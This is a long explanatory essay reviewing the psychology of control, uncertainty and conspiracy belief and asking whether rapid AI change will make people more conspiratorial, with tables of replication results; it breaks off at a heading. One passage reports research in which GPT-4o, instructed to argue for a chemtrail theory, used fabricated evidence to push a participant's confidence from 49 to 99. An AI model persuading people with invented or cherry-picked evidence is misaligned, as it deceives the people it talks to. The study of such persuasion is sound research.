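# Will AI-driven uncertainty make populations more conspiratorial and easier to manipulate?

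## The claim, its steps and the terms it uses

Conspiracy theories explain events by secret plots. In the 1990s, psychologists began to study who believes them and why. One popular answer is that people who feel powerless to influence what happens to them turn to stories in which somebody is in charge. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, found versions of this idea all over popular science and in much academic writing, but doubted it.

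The rapid spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has given the idea a new application. The worry is roughly that AI is changing work, schools and the news faster than most people can follow, and that hardly anyone outside the industry has a say in it. On this account, people who feel they have no control over these changes begin to suspect that someone is imposing them on purpose. Their suspicion makes them easy targets for propagandists, who can use AI systems to manipulate them. It also leads them to dismiss accurate statements about the risks of AI, since those come from the companies, scientists and officials they suspect.

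That is really five claims:

1. Rapid AI change lowers people's sense of control.
2. A lower sense of control causes people to believe conspiracy theories.
3. The effect is large enough to change whole populations, and not only volunteers in a laboratory.
4. People in that state are easier to manipulate, including by AI systems.
5. They discount true claims about AI safety, meaning claims about how dangerous AI systems are and how well anyone can keep them in check.

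Step 2 usually rests on compensatory control theory, which holds that people who lose personal control make up for it by seeing more order, or more powerful agents, in the world. *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports the experiments that later researchers tried to repeat.

Each step can hold or fail independently of the others. AI might leave people feeling powerless without making them more conspiratorial. In one of the analyses in *Free from conspiracies*, people who saw their society as less free also felt less in control, but lack of control did not reliably predict conspiracy belief after adjusting for political anger and perceived freedom. Anger did predict it. Manipulation does not require the earlier steps, because an AI system could persuade even contented, trusting people of a falsehood. People might also discount what AI companies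 say about safety simply because the companies have a commercial interest in saying it. That could be good judgement, since calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the source is, is sometimes low.

### Control and uncertainty

Perceived control is how far a person believes they can bring about outcomes they want and prevent ones they do not. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from the psychologist Ellen Skinner. A person may have more or less control than they believe.

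Psychologists also distinguish personal control, over one's own life, from socio-political control, over what governments and other large institutions do. A software developer with savings and two job offers can feel fully in charge of her career and still feel unable to affect what her government does about AI.

Personal and socio-political control may relate differently to conspiracy thinking. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) analysed questionnaires from 274 people on a German university's mailing list. Those who felt less socio-political control were somewhat more inclined to conspiracy thinking (a correlation of −0.22, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). For personal control the correlation was 0.03, which is close to zero, but answers to the personal-control questions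 were not very consistent with one another. Stojanov and colleagues used a more consistent questionnaire about mastery of one's own life and found a correlation of −0.24 among 272 online workers, so it is too early to rule out a link with personal control. Anyone who argues that AI "takes away control" still has to specify which kind, because losing a job is different from losing faith in parliament.

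Uncertainty is not knowing what is true or what will happen. It often comes with a loss of control, which is probably why people confuse the two, but either can occur alone. A translator whose employer has told her that an AI system will take over her work on the first of March knows what will happen but can do nothing about it. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but he chose to play, sets his own stake and can leave whenever he likes. Few people would expect his uncertainty to make him suspect secret plots.

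*What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023) separates the wish for knowledge and certainty from the wish to feel safe and in control as motives for believing conspiracy theories. The two are harder to separate in experiments. The usual way to lower people's sense of control in a laboratory is to have them write about a time when they had none, and Bukowski and colleagues warn that this can also produce anxiety and a general state of uncertainty. If such a task changes what people believe, it is not obvious whether the reduced sense of control, the anxiety or the uncertainty caused the change.

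### Conspiracy theories, beliefs and mentality

A conspiracy theory is a claim that two or more actors secretly coordinated for a harmful end, on a matter of public interest. This definition largely follows Douglas and Sutton, who narrow the dictionary sense of "conspiracy". Friends planning a surprise birthday party fit the dictionary sense but not the narrower one, because the party harms nobody and is not a matter of public interest.

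Under this definition, a conspiracy theory can be true. People close to President Nixon secretly paid for the silence of the burglars whom police had caught in the Democratic Party's Watergate offices, and anyone who said so in the summer of 1972 was putting forward a conspiracy theory. Douglas and Sutton add the condition that the plot is not public knowledge, which gives some odd results. By that rule, the Watergate story stopped being a conspiracy theory once the public accepted it. The belief that al-Qaeda secretly planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 is not a conspiracy theory, but the belief that Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, planned them is. Douglas and Sutton admit that the rule is fuzzy, since nobody can say how many people have to accept a story before it becomes public knowledge.

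Researchers disagree about whether conspiracy theories are false by definition. Stojanov and colleagues describe them as implausible, unwarranted claims. *What is so special about conspiracy theories?* (Nera and Schöpfer, 2023) defines them as claims that someone is pervasively lying to the public so that a group can pursue a harmful, self-serving agenda, whether or not the claims are true. This second definition is better for a question about AI because it doesn't assume that a suspicious public is mistaken. For example, an allegation that an AI company hid an alarming test result would be a conspiracy theory, but it might be true.

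Most of the theories that turn up in experiments are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and an AI fact-checker with web access rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. But *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, a commentary in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, argues that politicians and businesspeople have often coordinated in secret at the public's expense, and that researchers who test people only on implausible theories will unsurprisingly find that believers reason badly.

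Conspiracy belief means accepting one or more specific conspiracy theories, such as that Princess Diana was assassinated. Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to explain events by secret plots, and psychologists measure it with abstract statements. In Bruder and colleagues' questionnaire, respondents rate five such statements from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certain). Two of them are that secret organizations greatly influence political decisions and that politicians usually hide the true motives for their decisions.

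Someone can agree with both of those statements and still think that Diana died in an ordinary car crash. English-speaking respondents gave the one about politicians' motives an average of 8.1. They had volunteered for an online study of conspiracy theories, so the figure does not describe the general public, but plenty of level-headed people would presumably agree that politicians hide their motives. But in the same study, scores for conspiracy mentality correlated with belief in each of 33 specific theories, at between 0.37 and 0.76. Bruder and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who saw a plot behind John F. Kennedy's assassination were more likely than others to see one behind the success of the energy drink Red Bull, a theory that psychologists had made up for their study.

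For AI, this is the difference between a public that believes a particular false story about AI and one that has grown more suspicious of everything. General suspicion would be worse, because correcting any one story would probably leave most of that suspicion in place.

### Persuasion, manipulation and epistemic security

Persuasion is any change of belief through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Costello and colleagues describe a participant who rated their confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour at 49 out of 100. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue for the theory. It did so with fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99. In a second conversation, the model rebutted the false claims, and confidence dropped to 10. Both conversations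 were persuasion, but only the first was manipulation, because it relied on fabricated evidence.

It is harder to say what counts as manipulation when the facts are true. In another experiment, the same researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, compared with 12 to 14 points in the earlier experiments, and only about 6% of its checkable claims were plainly false. Picking true facts to lead someone to a false conclusion is honest in one sense but deceptive in another. When it works, "manipulation" seems a fair word for it, though reasonable people could object.

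The distinction also makes step 4 harder to establish than it looks. Someone who readily changes their mind when shown good evidence is easy to persuade but may be hard to manipulate. Researchers would have to show that people who feel powerless or suspicious are easier to deceive, not just easier to persuade.

Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce, share and act on reliable information, including under attack or in a crisis. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) emphasises defence against threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess information. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, emphasises the collective ability to produce and exchange trustworthy information.

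Either way, it is a property of a society that can't be found by adding up individual beliefs. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* opens with an imagined bank panic that deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) help spread. A depositor who queues for her savings because everybody else is queuing may not believe anything false, but the bank can still fail.

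### Reading the numbers

Experiments on AI and belief often report **points on a 0–100 scale**, where 0 means the participant is sure a theory is false and 100 means they are sure it is true. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people started at 55 on average, and a conversation with an AI system that argued for the theory added 13.6 points. The **effect size d** is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A d of 0.2 is small. It means that a random person from the higher-scoring group would score above a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. At a d of 0.5, this would happen 64% of the time.

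The 13.6 points are equivalent to a Hedges' g, a measure similar to d, of 1.19. This looks very large, partly because all the participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so their starting scores were close together, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. In a group with a standard deviation of 30, the same 13.6 points would give a d of about 0.45.

A **correlation, r**, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) treats 0.10 as small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large. A correlation does not show what causes what. Feeling powerless might lead to conspiracy belief, but conspiracy belief might also make people feel powerless. Douglas and Sutton describe an experiment in which people who read about sinister government plots felt more powerless afterwards than people who read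 refutations.

Correlations also shrink along a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that exposure to AI change has a 0.20 correlation with lower perceived control, that lower control has a 0.20 correlation with conspiracy belief, and that nothing else links exposure to conspiracy belief. Exposure and conspiracy belief would then correlate at 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, which is below the 0.05 that Biddlestone and colleagues call very small.

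The **p value** is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. In one of Stojanov and colleagues' experiments, people who had recalled an event beyond their control scored lower on conspiracy thinking than people who had described last night's dinner (d = 0.27, p = 0.07). The theory predicts the opposite, but the difference is not significant, so neither side can conclude much from it.

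**Statistical power** is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The same researchers calculated that they needed 246 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the average size in psychology, and they recruited 301. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many people, so a study of respectable size can easily miss a small effect. Small studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't. This is called publication bias, and it inflates the average effect in the published literature.

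A high p value cannot show that there is no effect, but a **Bayes factor** can give some evidence for that. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If the Bayes factor in favour of "no effect" is 5, the data are five times as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival, and someone who began at even odds should now put the odds of "no effect" at 5 to 1. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* (Dienes, 2014) describes a convention in which a factor above 3 or below 1/3 counts as substantial evidence and anything in between as weak.

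*Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) used this method to argue that attempts to lower people's sense of control had no effect on whether they saw patterns or plots that were not there. The method requires the researcher to specify how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts, and data that are strong evidence against a large effect may provide almost no evidence about a tiny one.

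## Why a loss of control might lead to conspiracy belief

Compensatory control theory holds that people want control mostly because they need to see the world as orderly. On this view, losing control is upsetting because it suggests that things happen at random. *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control* (Noordewier and Rutjens, 2020) explains that this sense of order can come from almost any source, so someone who feels helpless can compensate by believing that a god or a competent government keeps events predictable. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains why this should help: people can only expect their own actions to work in a world that behaves regularly, so they need to believe the world is orderly before they can feel in control.

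### From helplessness to a plot

Suppose a shopkeeper's sales collapse and she can't find out why. She has lost control over something that matters to her, and she feels bad about it.

There is fairly good evidence that losing control feels bad. Noordewier and Rutjens asked 161 students to write about an event over which they had no control, without specifying whether it should be pleasant or unpleasant. The students rated their lack of control at 2.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 7 (pleasant). Those with a stronger need for structure tended to rate it somewhat lower (a correlation of −0.25), as one would expect if disorder is what bothers people. *Thought-control difficulty motivates structure seeking* connects the bad feeling to the search for structure. People who had more trouble controlling their own thoughts were more likely to see objects in visual noise, and unpleasant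 agitation statistically accounted for the link.

People then search for order, and Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, distinguish four ways they do it. The shopkeeper might build confidence in her own abilities, trust something powerful that she thinks is on her side, or look for clear rules about what brings customers back. She might also turn to simple, consistent explanations of anything at all, even matters unrelated to her shop, a strategy the paper calls "nonspecific structure". The paper predicts that people will accept such explanations even when the content is unwelcome, such as a gloomy but definite view of their own health.

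A conspiracy theory fits that description. If the shopkeeper decides that her wholesalers and a supermarket chain have secretly agreed to ruin her, she is still losing money and now believes she has enemies, but her losses no longer look like chance. *Regulatory Focus and Conspiratorial Perceptions* (Whitson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) makes the general argument that conspiracy theories, though they may be ominous, connect separate events to the plans of secret actors.

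Landau, Kay and Whitson combined 55 studies and found that lowering control increased the preference for nonspecific structure, with an average correlation of 0.25 (a d of about 0.5). This average covers pattern recognition, causal reasoning and much else, so it does not show how much of the effect carries over to conspiracy belief. Any publication bias in the studies would also affect the average.

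### The 2008 experiments

*Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* opens with some suggestive observations. Trobriand Islanders who fish in the deep sea have far more fishing rituals than those who fish in shallow water. Parachutists are more likely to see a nonexistent figure in visual noise just before a jump than earlier. First-year business students suspect conspiracies more readily than second-years. These observations don't show that lack of control is the cause. First-year students, for example, differ from second-years in many other ways. So Whitson and Galinsky ran six experiments in which they tried to lower people's sense of control. They then measured "illusory pattern perception", which is seeing a meaningful connection among random or unrelated things. They counted conspiracy perceptions as one form of it.

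The table gives the main results. The numbers of people follow from the paper's test statistics.

| Experiment | People | What lowered control | Measure | Low control | Comparison | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | Random feedback | Need for structure | 44.9 | 38.2 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 36 | Random feedback | Images seen in 12 pictures without any | 5.16 | 3.47 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 41 | Recalled event | Superstitious connection | 4.92 | 3.50 | 0.05 |
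| 4 | 25 | Recalled threatening event | Images seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 25 | Recalled threatening event | Likelihood of conspiracy | 4.42 | 3.50 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 44 | News of a volatile market | Bad news remembered about company B (true number: 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 50 | Recalled event | Images seen in 12 pictures without any | 5.44 | 3.24 and 3.47 | 0.03 |
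| 6 | 50 | Recalled event | Likelihood of conspiracy | 4.76 | 4.18 and 4.20 | 0.04 |

In the first two experiments, participants had to identify concepts. Some got feedback unrelated to their answers, while the comparison group got none. The people who had received random feedback then scored higher on a questionnaire about wanting life to be simple and manageable. In the second experiment, participants looked at 24 grainy pictures. Half contained a faint image, which nearly everybody saw. Software had removed the image from the other half, and the random-feedback group reported seeing more images in these than the comparison group did, although the difference was not significant.

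The third experiment introduced the method that most later researchers copied. Participants wrote about a time when they had either lacked control or been fully in control. They then read three stories in which a harmless habit came before an outcome, such as knocking on wood before a meeting where one's idea is approved. Those who had recalled lacking control saw more of a connection between the habit and the outcome, and worried more about what they would do in such situations in future.

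The fourth experiment matters most for conspiracy belief. All participants recalled a threatening event, but half chose one in which they had some control and half chose one in which they had none. This was meant to separate lack of control from fear, and two raters who did not know the hypothesis found no difference in how threatening the events were. Participants then read ambiguous stories in which several people might or might not have coordinated to cause an event. In one, office e-mail traffic increases and the reader then misses a promotion. The group that recalled having no control rated coordination as more likely (4.42 versus 3.50).

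That is a difference of 0.92 points. The groups' standard deviations were 1.1 and 1.0, so the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations (d ≈ 0.9). A random person from the low-control group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 73% of the time. This would be a very large effect for a few minutes of writing. But the experiment had only 25 people, and the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval) is roughly 0.05 to 1.7. In groups that small, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.83 to be significant, so any significant result was bound to look large, even if the true effect was small.

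In the fifth experiment, participants read either that the stock market was volatile ("Rough Seas Ahead for Investors") or that it was stable. They then read 24 good and 12 bad statements about two companies, split 16 to 8 for company A and 8 to 4 for company B, so the proportions were identical. Readers of the volatile story remembered more bad items about company B than they had read, and only 25% of them (5 of 20) chose to invest in it, compared with 58% of the others (14 of 24). But both groups had the same choice to make and differed only in how predictable the market seemed, so this looks more like evidence about uncertainty than about control. The experiment also didn't involve conspiracies.

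In their last experiment, Whitson and Galinsky tested a remedy called self-affirmation, a standard procedure that reduces several kinds of distress. Participants recalled a time when they lacked control, then filled in a questionnaire about either the value they had earlier picked as most important to them or the one they cared about least. A baseline group skipped the recall task. People who had affirmed their most important value saw no more images or conspiracies than the baseline group, but those asked about their least important value saw more of both.

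Whitson and Galinsky took this as a sign that people see patterns to relieve discomfort, since relieving it another way removed the effect. If so, the effect may be fragile. One short questionnaire was enough to remove it, so everyday thoughts about family, faith or work one is proud of might remove it too.

### How much weight the 2008 results can bear

The experiments that asked about conspiracies all had results in the same direction. The best evidence is an additional test with 86 participants, which the paper describes only in a note. Some participants read stories about plots against themselves, and others read about plots against someone else. People who had recalled a lack of control saw more conspiracy in both kinds of story (d of roughly 0.6 to 0.75, combined p = 0.002).

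The main results are less convincing. Every p value in the table lies between 0.02 and 0.09. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will get a p value below 0.01 more often than not, so this many results close to the threshold suggests that some luck was involved. Whitson and Galinsky admitted that their samples were small, but argued that the large effects and the consistent pattern made up for it. However, small studies reach significance only when they find large effects, which weakens that argument.

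The result of the sixth experiment also depends on how one analyses it. The researchers compared the unaffirmed group with the other two groups combined, which is legitimate if they had predicted beforehand which group would stand out. But an ordinary test of whether the three groups differed at all gave p = 0.13 for conspiracies and 0.09 for images. If the three groups were about equal in size, the gap between the unaffirmed group and the baseline group would not have been significant by itself.

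That gap matters because the third and fourth experiments had no neutral group. They compared people who recalled lacking control with people who recalled having it. The difference could arise because recalling a lack of control makes people more suspicious or because recalling control makes them less so, and only the first explanation supports the worry about AI.

There is also some doubt about what the recall task does to people. After the Leiden students wrote about their uncontrollable event, they rated their control over it at 1.8 out of 7. But when asked whether they were merely an actor in their own life (1) or its director (7), they averaged 4.25, which does not suggest that they felt helpless. Noordewier and Rutjens had no comparison group in that study, so we can't tell whether the memory had lowered the second score.

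### Powerful enemies and a metro line

*An Existential Function of Enemyship* (Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild, 2010) draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker's idea that people would rather have one powerful enemy than face countless unrelated dangers. A disease or a car crash can come from anywhere, but a person can at least keep an eye on an enemy. If Becker was right, people who feel less in control should exaggerate how powerful their enemies are.

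Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes how the researchers tested this at the University of Kansas during the 2008 US presidential campaign. Half of the students thought about how far they could control serious dangers, such as catching a disease, and the other half thought about their control over trivial things, such as how much television they watched. The first group then believed more strongly than the second that the opponents of their favoured candidate were tampering with voting machines to steal the election. Unlike the office stories, this belief is plainly a conspiracy theory. But thinking about disease and unemployment probably also makes people anxious, so control may not be the only cause of the result.

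In another of the experiments, students read that the government was coping well with the recession and with crime, or that it was failing, and then said whether a friend, an enemy or chance had caused various events. Sullivan and colleagues found that students were especially likely to blame an enemy when society seemed disordered. When society seemed orderly, a threat to their control instead led them to credit the government with more power, according to the group's later book chapter, *Searching for the root of all evil* (2014).

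The last experiment tested whether a powerful enemy makes people feel better. Participants who had been thinking about their lack of control read about the terrorist group al-Qaeda. Those who read that it was mysterious and poorly understood felt more in control afterwards, and saw less random danger in their future, than those who read that it was weak or that its powers were well understood. This surprising result is the most direct evidence that believing in a shadowy enemy can make people feel more in control, as the theory requires.

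Van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, added the missing neutral group. Their first study concerned Amsterdam's North-South metro line, whose construction damaged the foundations of many houses. Participants rated claims about the project, for example that councillors had taken money from construction companies. People who had first written about being in control were less suspicious of the council than people in a neutral condition. Oaklander (2015), in the *Time* article *Here's Why People Believe In Conspiracy Theories*, reports that there were 119 participants and that the comparison group had written about lacking control. The accounts differ on the comparison group, which matters because only a neutral group can show which memory has the effect.

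If the comparison with a neutral group is right, the study supports the idea that a sense of control makes people less suspicious, but it does not show that losing control makes them more suspicious than usual.

The second study used a survey of Americans from the last months of 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. The more people feared the "millennium bug", Oaklander reports, the more they believed in other conspiracy theories, for example about Kennedy's death or UFOs. This is an obvious precedent for AI, because the public was anxious about a technology that few people understood. But fear of computer failure is not the same as low perceived control, and people who already distrusted the authorities may have been more inclined to fear the bug. These explanations can't be separated with a survey taken at one time.

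*The emotional roots of conspiratorial perceptions, system justification, and belief in the paranormal* compared emotions that involve uncertainty, such as worry, surprise and hope, with emotions that do not, such as anger and contentment. The uncertain emotions made people more accepting of conspiracies and the paranormal, even though some of them, like hope, are pleasant. This suggests that uncertainty about the world might be enough to encourage conspiracy belief without any loss of control. However, the survey in *Free from conspiracies* found that political anger predicted conspiracy belief. Both findings can be true, since a passing mood in a laboratory is different from a lasting grievance, but they make it harder to say which feelings matter.

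Stojanov and colleagues later judged that the 2008, 2010 and 2015 experiments all had too few participants to reliably detect an effect of typical size.

### Is a plot any comfort?

There would be reasons to doubt the theory even if the experiments were stronger. The most obvious is that believing in a secret, malevolent group seems unlikely to comfort people. Stojanov and colleagues point out that conspiracy theories portray familiar institutions as a sham. Anyone who believed that would have less to rely on than before.

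Supporters reply that people prefer an unpleasant order to none. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology has published a version of this argument, in which a world secretly run by powerful people may be less frightening than a world of accidents, because it can at least be controlled. Besides the al-Qaeda result, supporters can cite a climate change experiment described in *Searching for the root of all evil*. Participants read that the causes of climate change were poorly understood. They felt more in control if they then read about oil companies, which they could blame, than if they read about the Amish.

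But reading about plots can also leave people feeling more powerless, as it did in an experiment on vaccine conspiracy theories that Stojanov and colleagues cite. These findings may not conflict. Oil companies really do contribute to climate change, so reading about them may have helped people understand the problem, whereas coming to believe that one's doctors are lying takes away a source of help. On that reading, blaming a known culprit can be reassuring, but losing faith in the institutions one depends on is not. The conspiracy theories that people worry about in connection with AI would mostly undermine faith in such institutions, since they accuse companies, scientists and governments.

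Stojanov and colleagues also argue that conspiracy theories offer too much order. People like a world that makes sense, but a theory in which every stray fact is part of the plan goes well beyond that. This objection is plausible but difficult to test, because it is hard to say how much order is too much.

A more serious problem is that people who feel helpless can find order more easily in religion, government, science or a belief in progress, none of which carries the stigma of a conspiracy theory. The experiment about the recession suggests that people turn to belief in enemies when their institutions seem to be failing, which would make conspiracy belief a last resort. If so, losing control to AI would push people towards conspiracy theories mainly in countries where they also think the government can't cope. Stojanov and colleagues tried to confirm this by describing a hurricane that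 was handled well or badly, and found no effect.

The variety of alternatives also makes the theory hard to refute. If a threat to control does not increase belief in conspiracies, a supporter can always say that the participants found order somewhere else. It is also unclear what surveys should find if the theory is true. People who feel helpless should be drawn to conspiracy theories, but if those beliefs then restore their sense of control, believers should feel no more helpless than anybody else. Stojanov and colleagues reasonably ask whether the theory predicts a positive or a negative correlation between sense of control and conspiracy belief.

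The remaining objection is that the experiments may not have measured belief in conspiracy theories. Stojanov and colleagues do not think a hunch about colleagues, such as noticing that the boss has been sending a lot of e-mails, amounts to a conspiracy theory. They give the example of the "umbrella man", who opened an umbrella as President Kennedy's car approached. Seeing a link between the umbrella and the shooting might be the beginning of a conspiracy theory, but the theory itself would be something like a Soviet plot to kill Kennedy for political reasons.

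They make the same complaint about the Amsterdam study, because bribery in a construction project is ordinary corruption and reasonable to suspect. This seems half right. A secret payment to councillors is harmful and a matter of public interest, so it would arguably count under Douglas and Sutton's definition. But people who suspect bribery may just be well informed about construction projects, and suspecting a city council is very different from believing that a secret group runs the world.

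Whitson and colleagues partly met this objection by using real conspiracy theories, including the claims that aircraft trails are chemical agents and that energy-saving light bulbs make people easier to control. They asked 278 working Americans to write a few sentences about a hope, a duty or something an acquaintance was planning to do. Those who wrote about a hope scored lower on conspiracy belief than those who wrote about an acquaintance (d = 0.37). The researchers think this is because pursuing hopes makes people feel in control. They had also expected that thinking about duties would make people more watchful and so more conspiratorial, but it did not.

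A later experiment in the same series combined this exercise with the memory of losing control. The memory increased conspiracy belief among people who had thought about their hopes but made no difference to people who had thought about their duties. Unless that result is a fluke, a loss of control affects only some people's beliefs, and its effect on a whole population would depend on how many such people there are.

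## What happened when the experiments were repeated

Most of the experiments from 2008 to 2015 were small. Large replications began to appear in 2018, and nearly all failed to find the effect.

A direct replication repeats the original procedure and measure, while a conceptual one tests the same idea but changes the procedure, the measure or both. Bukowski and colleagues compared a selection of replication attempts in this field and counted only one as direct, and that one was about belief in God. None of the attempts they list reran the 2008 stories about office e-mails and missed promotions with a few hundred participants.

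This lets supporters of the theory answer any single failed replication by saying that the second team changed something important. But the worry about AI depends on an effect that holds for conspiracy belief in general. If losing control only made people suspicious of their bosses in one set of stories, it would hardly matter for politics.

### Seven experiments on patterns and plots

Van Elk and Lodder ran seven experiments for *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). Three were about magical thinking, one about conspiracy beliefs, one about paranormal beliefs and two about "agent detection", the tendency to sense that somebody is there.

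Van Elk and Lodder tried several control-threat manipulations, which are procedures meant to lower people's sense of control. In most cases, participants recalled an unpleasant event that they either could or could not control. In the conspiracy experiment, they then filled in a questionnaire about conspiracy beliefs. In another experiment, people read 64 short descriptions of situations with high or low control and looked for objects in grainy pictures like those from 2008. Some participants tried to solve impossible anagrams before rating their belief in precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events.

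None of the seven experiments provided evidence that a threat to control had the predicted effect, and the Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

### Six online studies of conspiracy belief

Stojanov and colleagues focused on conspiracy belief. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and analysed data from 1,712 of them after removing those who failed attention checks, guessed the study's purpose or ignored the instructions.

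The basic exercise followed the 2008 instructions almost word for word. One group described an event they had no control over, and a neutral group described last night's dinner. Some studies also had a group that described an event they had fully controlled. The table shows the average conspiracy scores, with the two hurricane conditions of the sixth study combined.

| Study | People | Exercise | Measure | Low control | Neutral | High control | p |
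|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | Describe one event | Conspiracy mentality, 1–7 | 3.66 | 3.99 | 3.84 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 271 | List ten situations | Conspiracy mentality, 1–7 | 3.96 | 3.77 | 3.94 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 195 | Describe one event | Conspiracy mentality, 1–7 | 3.33 | 3.19 | none | 0.35 |
| 4 | 192 | Describe one event | 15 specific theories, 1–9 | 3.27 | 3.31 | none | 0.88 |
| 5 | 281 | Describe one event | 14 specific theories, 1–7 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.13 | 0.78 |
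| 6 | 501 | Describe one event, read about a hurricane | Conspiracy mentality, 1–7 | 4.06 | 4.12 | none | 0.69 |

The first study is the most informative because its manipulation check showed that the exercise lowered people's sense of control. Participants rated statements such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me", which gave a sense-of-control score from 1 to 4. People who had recalled an uncontrollable event averaged 2.64, against 2.96 for those who had described their dinner, a fair-sized difference (d of about 0.58). But the group that had recalled an uncontrollable event had the lowest conspiracy scores of the three.

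People who had recalled being in control felt no more in control than the dinner group. Stojanov and colleagues note that others have also failed to raise people's sense of control above its normal level. The main finding of the Amsterdam metro study was that writing about being in control made people less suspicious. If such an exercise does not make people feel more in control, something else may have made them less suspicious.

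In the second study, participants listed ten situations in their lives that they either could or could not control. The exercise barely worked, and the low-control group felt only slightly less in control than the high-control group and no different from the neutral group.

The later studies each addressed a possible explanation for the null result. The third dropped the manipulation check, because some psychologists think that asking people about their sense of control can restore it, but the result did not change. Stojanov and colleagues remark that if a few questions were enough to restore control, people would hardly need to adopt an extreme belief system to do so. The fourth study replaced the abstract statements with specific theories, such as a plan by a "New World Order" to rule the world.

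The fifth study tested whether losing control draws people to theories in which a powerful group is controlling things, rather than to conspiracy theories in general, as it should if people want somebody to be in charge. The researchers collected 112 theories from one group of volunteers. Assistants rated how far each plot aimed at control, and other volunteers rated how believable and how typical the theories were. These ratings produced seven pairs of similarly believable theories. One pair matched the theory that Russia started the hippie movement to weaken America with the theory that Russia sent people into space before Yuri Gagarin and they died there. Recalling helplessness did not increase belief in either kind of theory, and there was no sign that it affected them differently (p = 0.32).

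The sixth study, which used the hurricane stories to make the government look competent or incompetent, was the largest, and it found nothing.

Stojanov and colleagues then pooled the studies, leaving out the second because its exercise had not lowered participants' sense of control relative to the neutral group. The pooled effect was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.13), meaning that the helpless groups were very slightly less conspiratorial. The researchers also calculated the probability of no effect after each study, starting from even odds. It was 0.90 to 0.93 for every study except the first, where it was 0.60 because the difference, though in the opposite direction to the one predicted, still counted as evidence of an effect.

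### How small an effect could the studies have missed?

An interval that reaches 0.13 does not rule out a small effect, and a small effect is all one should have expected. In the first study, the correlation between sense of control and conspiracy mentality was −0.24. Even if this correlation existed entirely because low control causes conspiracy thinking, the most generous assumption for the theory, an exercise that lowers the sense of control by 0.58 standard deviations should raise conspiracy mentality by only 0.58 × 0.24, or about 0.14 standard deviations.

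A study would need about 800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size that the surveys imply, and none of the six was close to that size. The pooled interval only just excludes such an effect. The six studies are therefore strong evidence against the large effects reported in 2008, but only weak evidence against this smaller one.

Even an effect this small could matter. If 20% of a country's people score above some threshold for strong conspiracy thinking, and scores follow a bell curve, raising everybody's score by 0.14 standard deviations would put about 24% above it. That change would be noticeable in an election, but it would require the generous assumption about causation to hold and the whole population to feel as helpless as people who have just written about their most helpless moment.

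Other researchers had also found no effect. According to Stojanov and colleagues, Hart and Graether (2018) found that control had no effect on answers to a general questionnaire, with items about, for example, secret drug experiments on the public. Brendan Nyhan and Thomas Zeitzoff gave participants in the Middle East and North Africa a list of specific theories, including one about a Jewish plan for world domination. In a passage quoted on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (Gelman (2018)), they write that their low-control exercise made no difference compared with either a high-control exercise or a baseline. They had preregistered the first comparison, meaning they committed to it in advance.

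Stojanov and colleagues estimated the statistical power of several of these studies, or their chance of detecting a real effect, assuming that effect was of average size for psychology. The studies that did not find the effect had higher power (0.88 for Nyhan and Zeitzoff's and 0.52 for Hart and Graether's) than those that did (0.17 for the first of the 2008 experiments and 0.18 for the work on powerful enemies).

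### The controlling God

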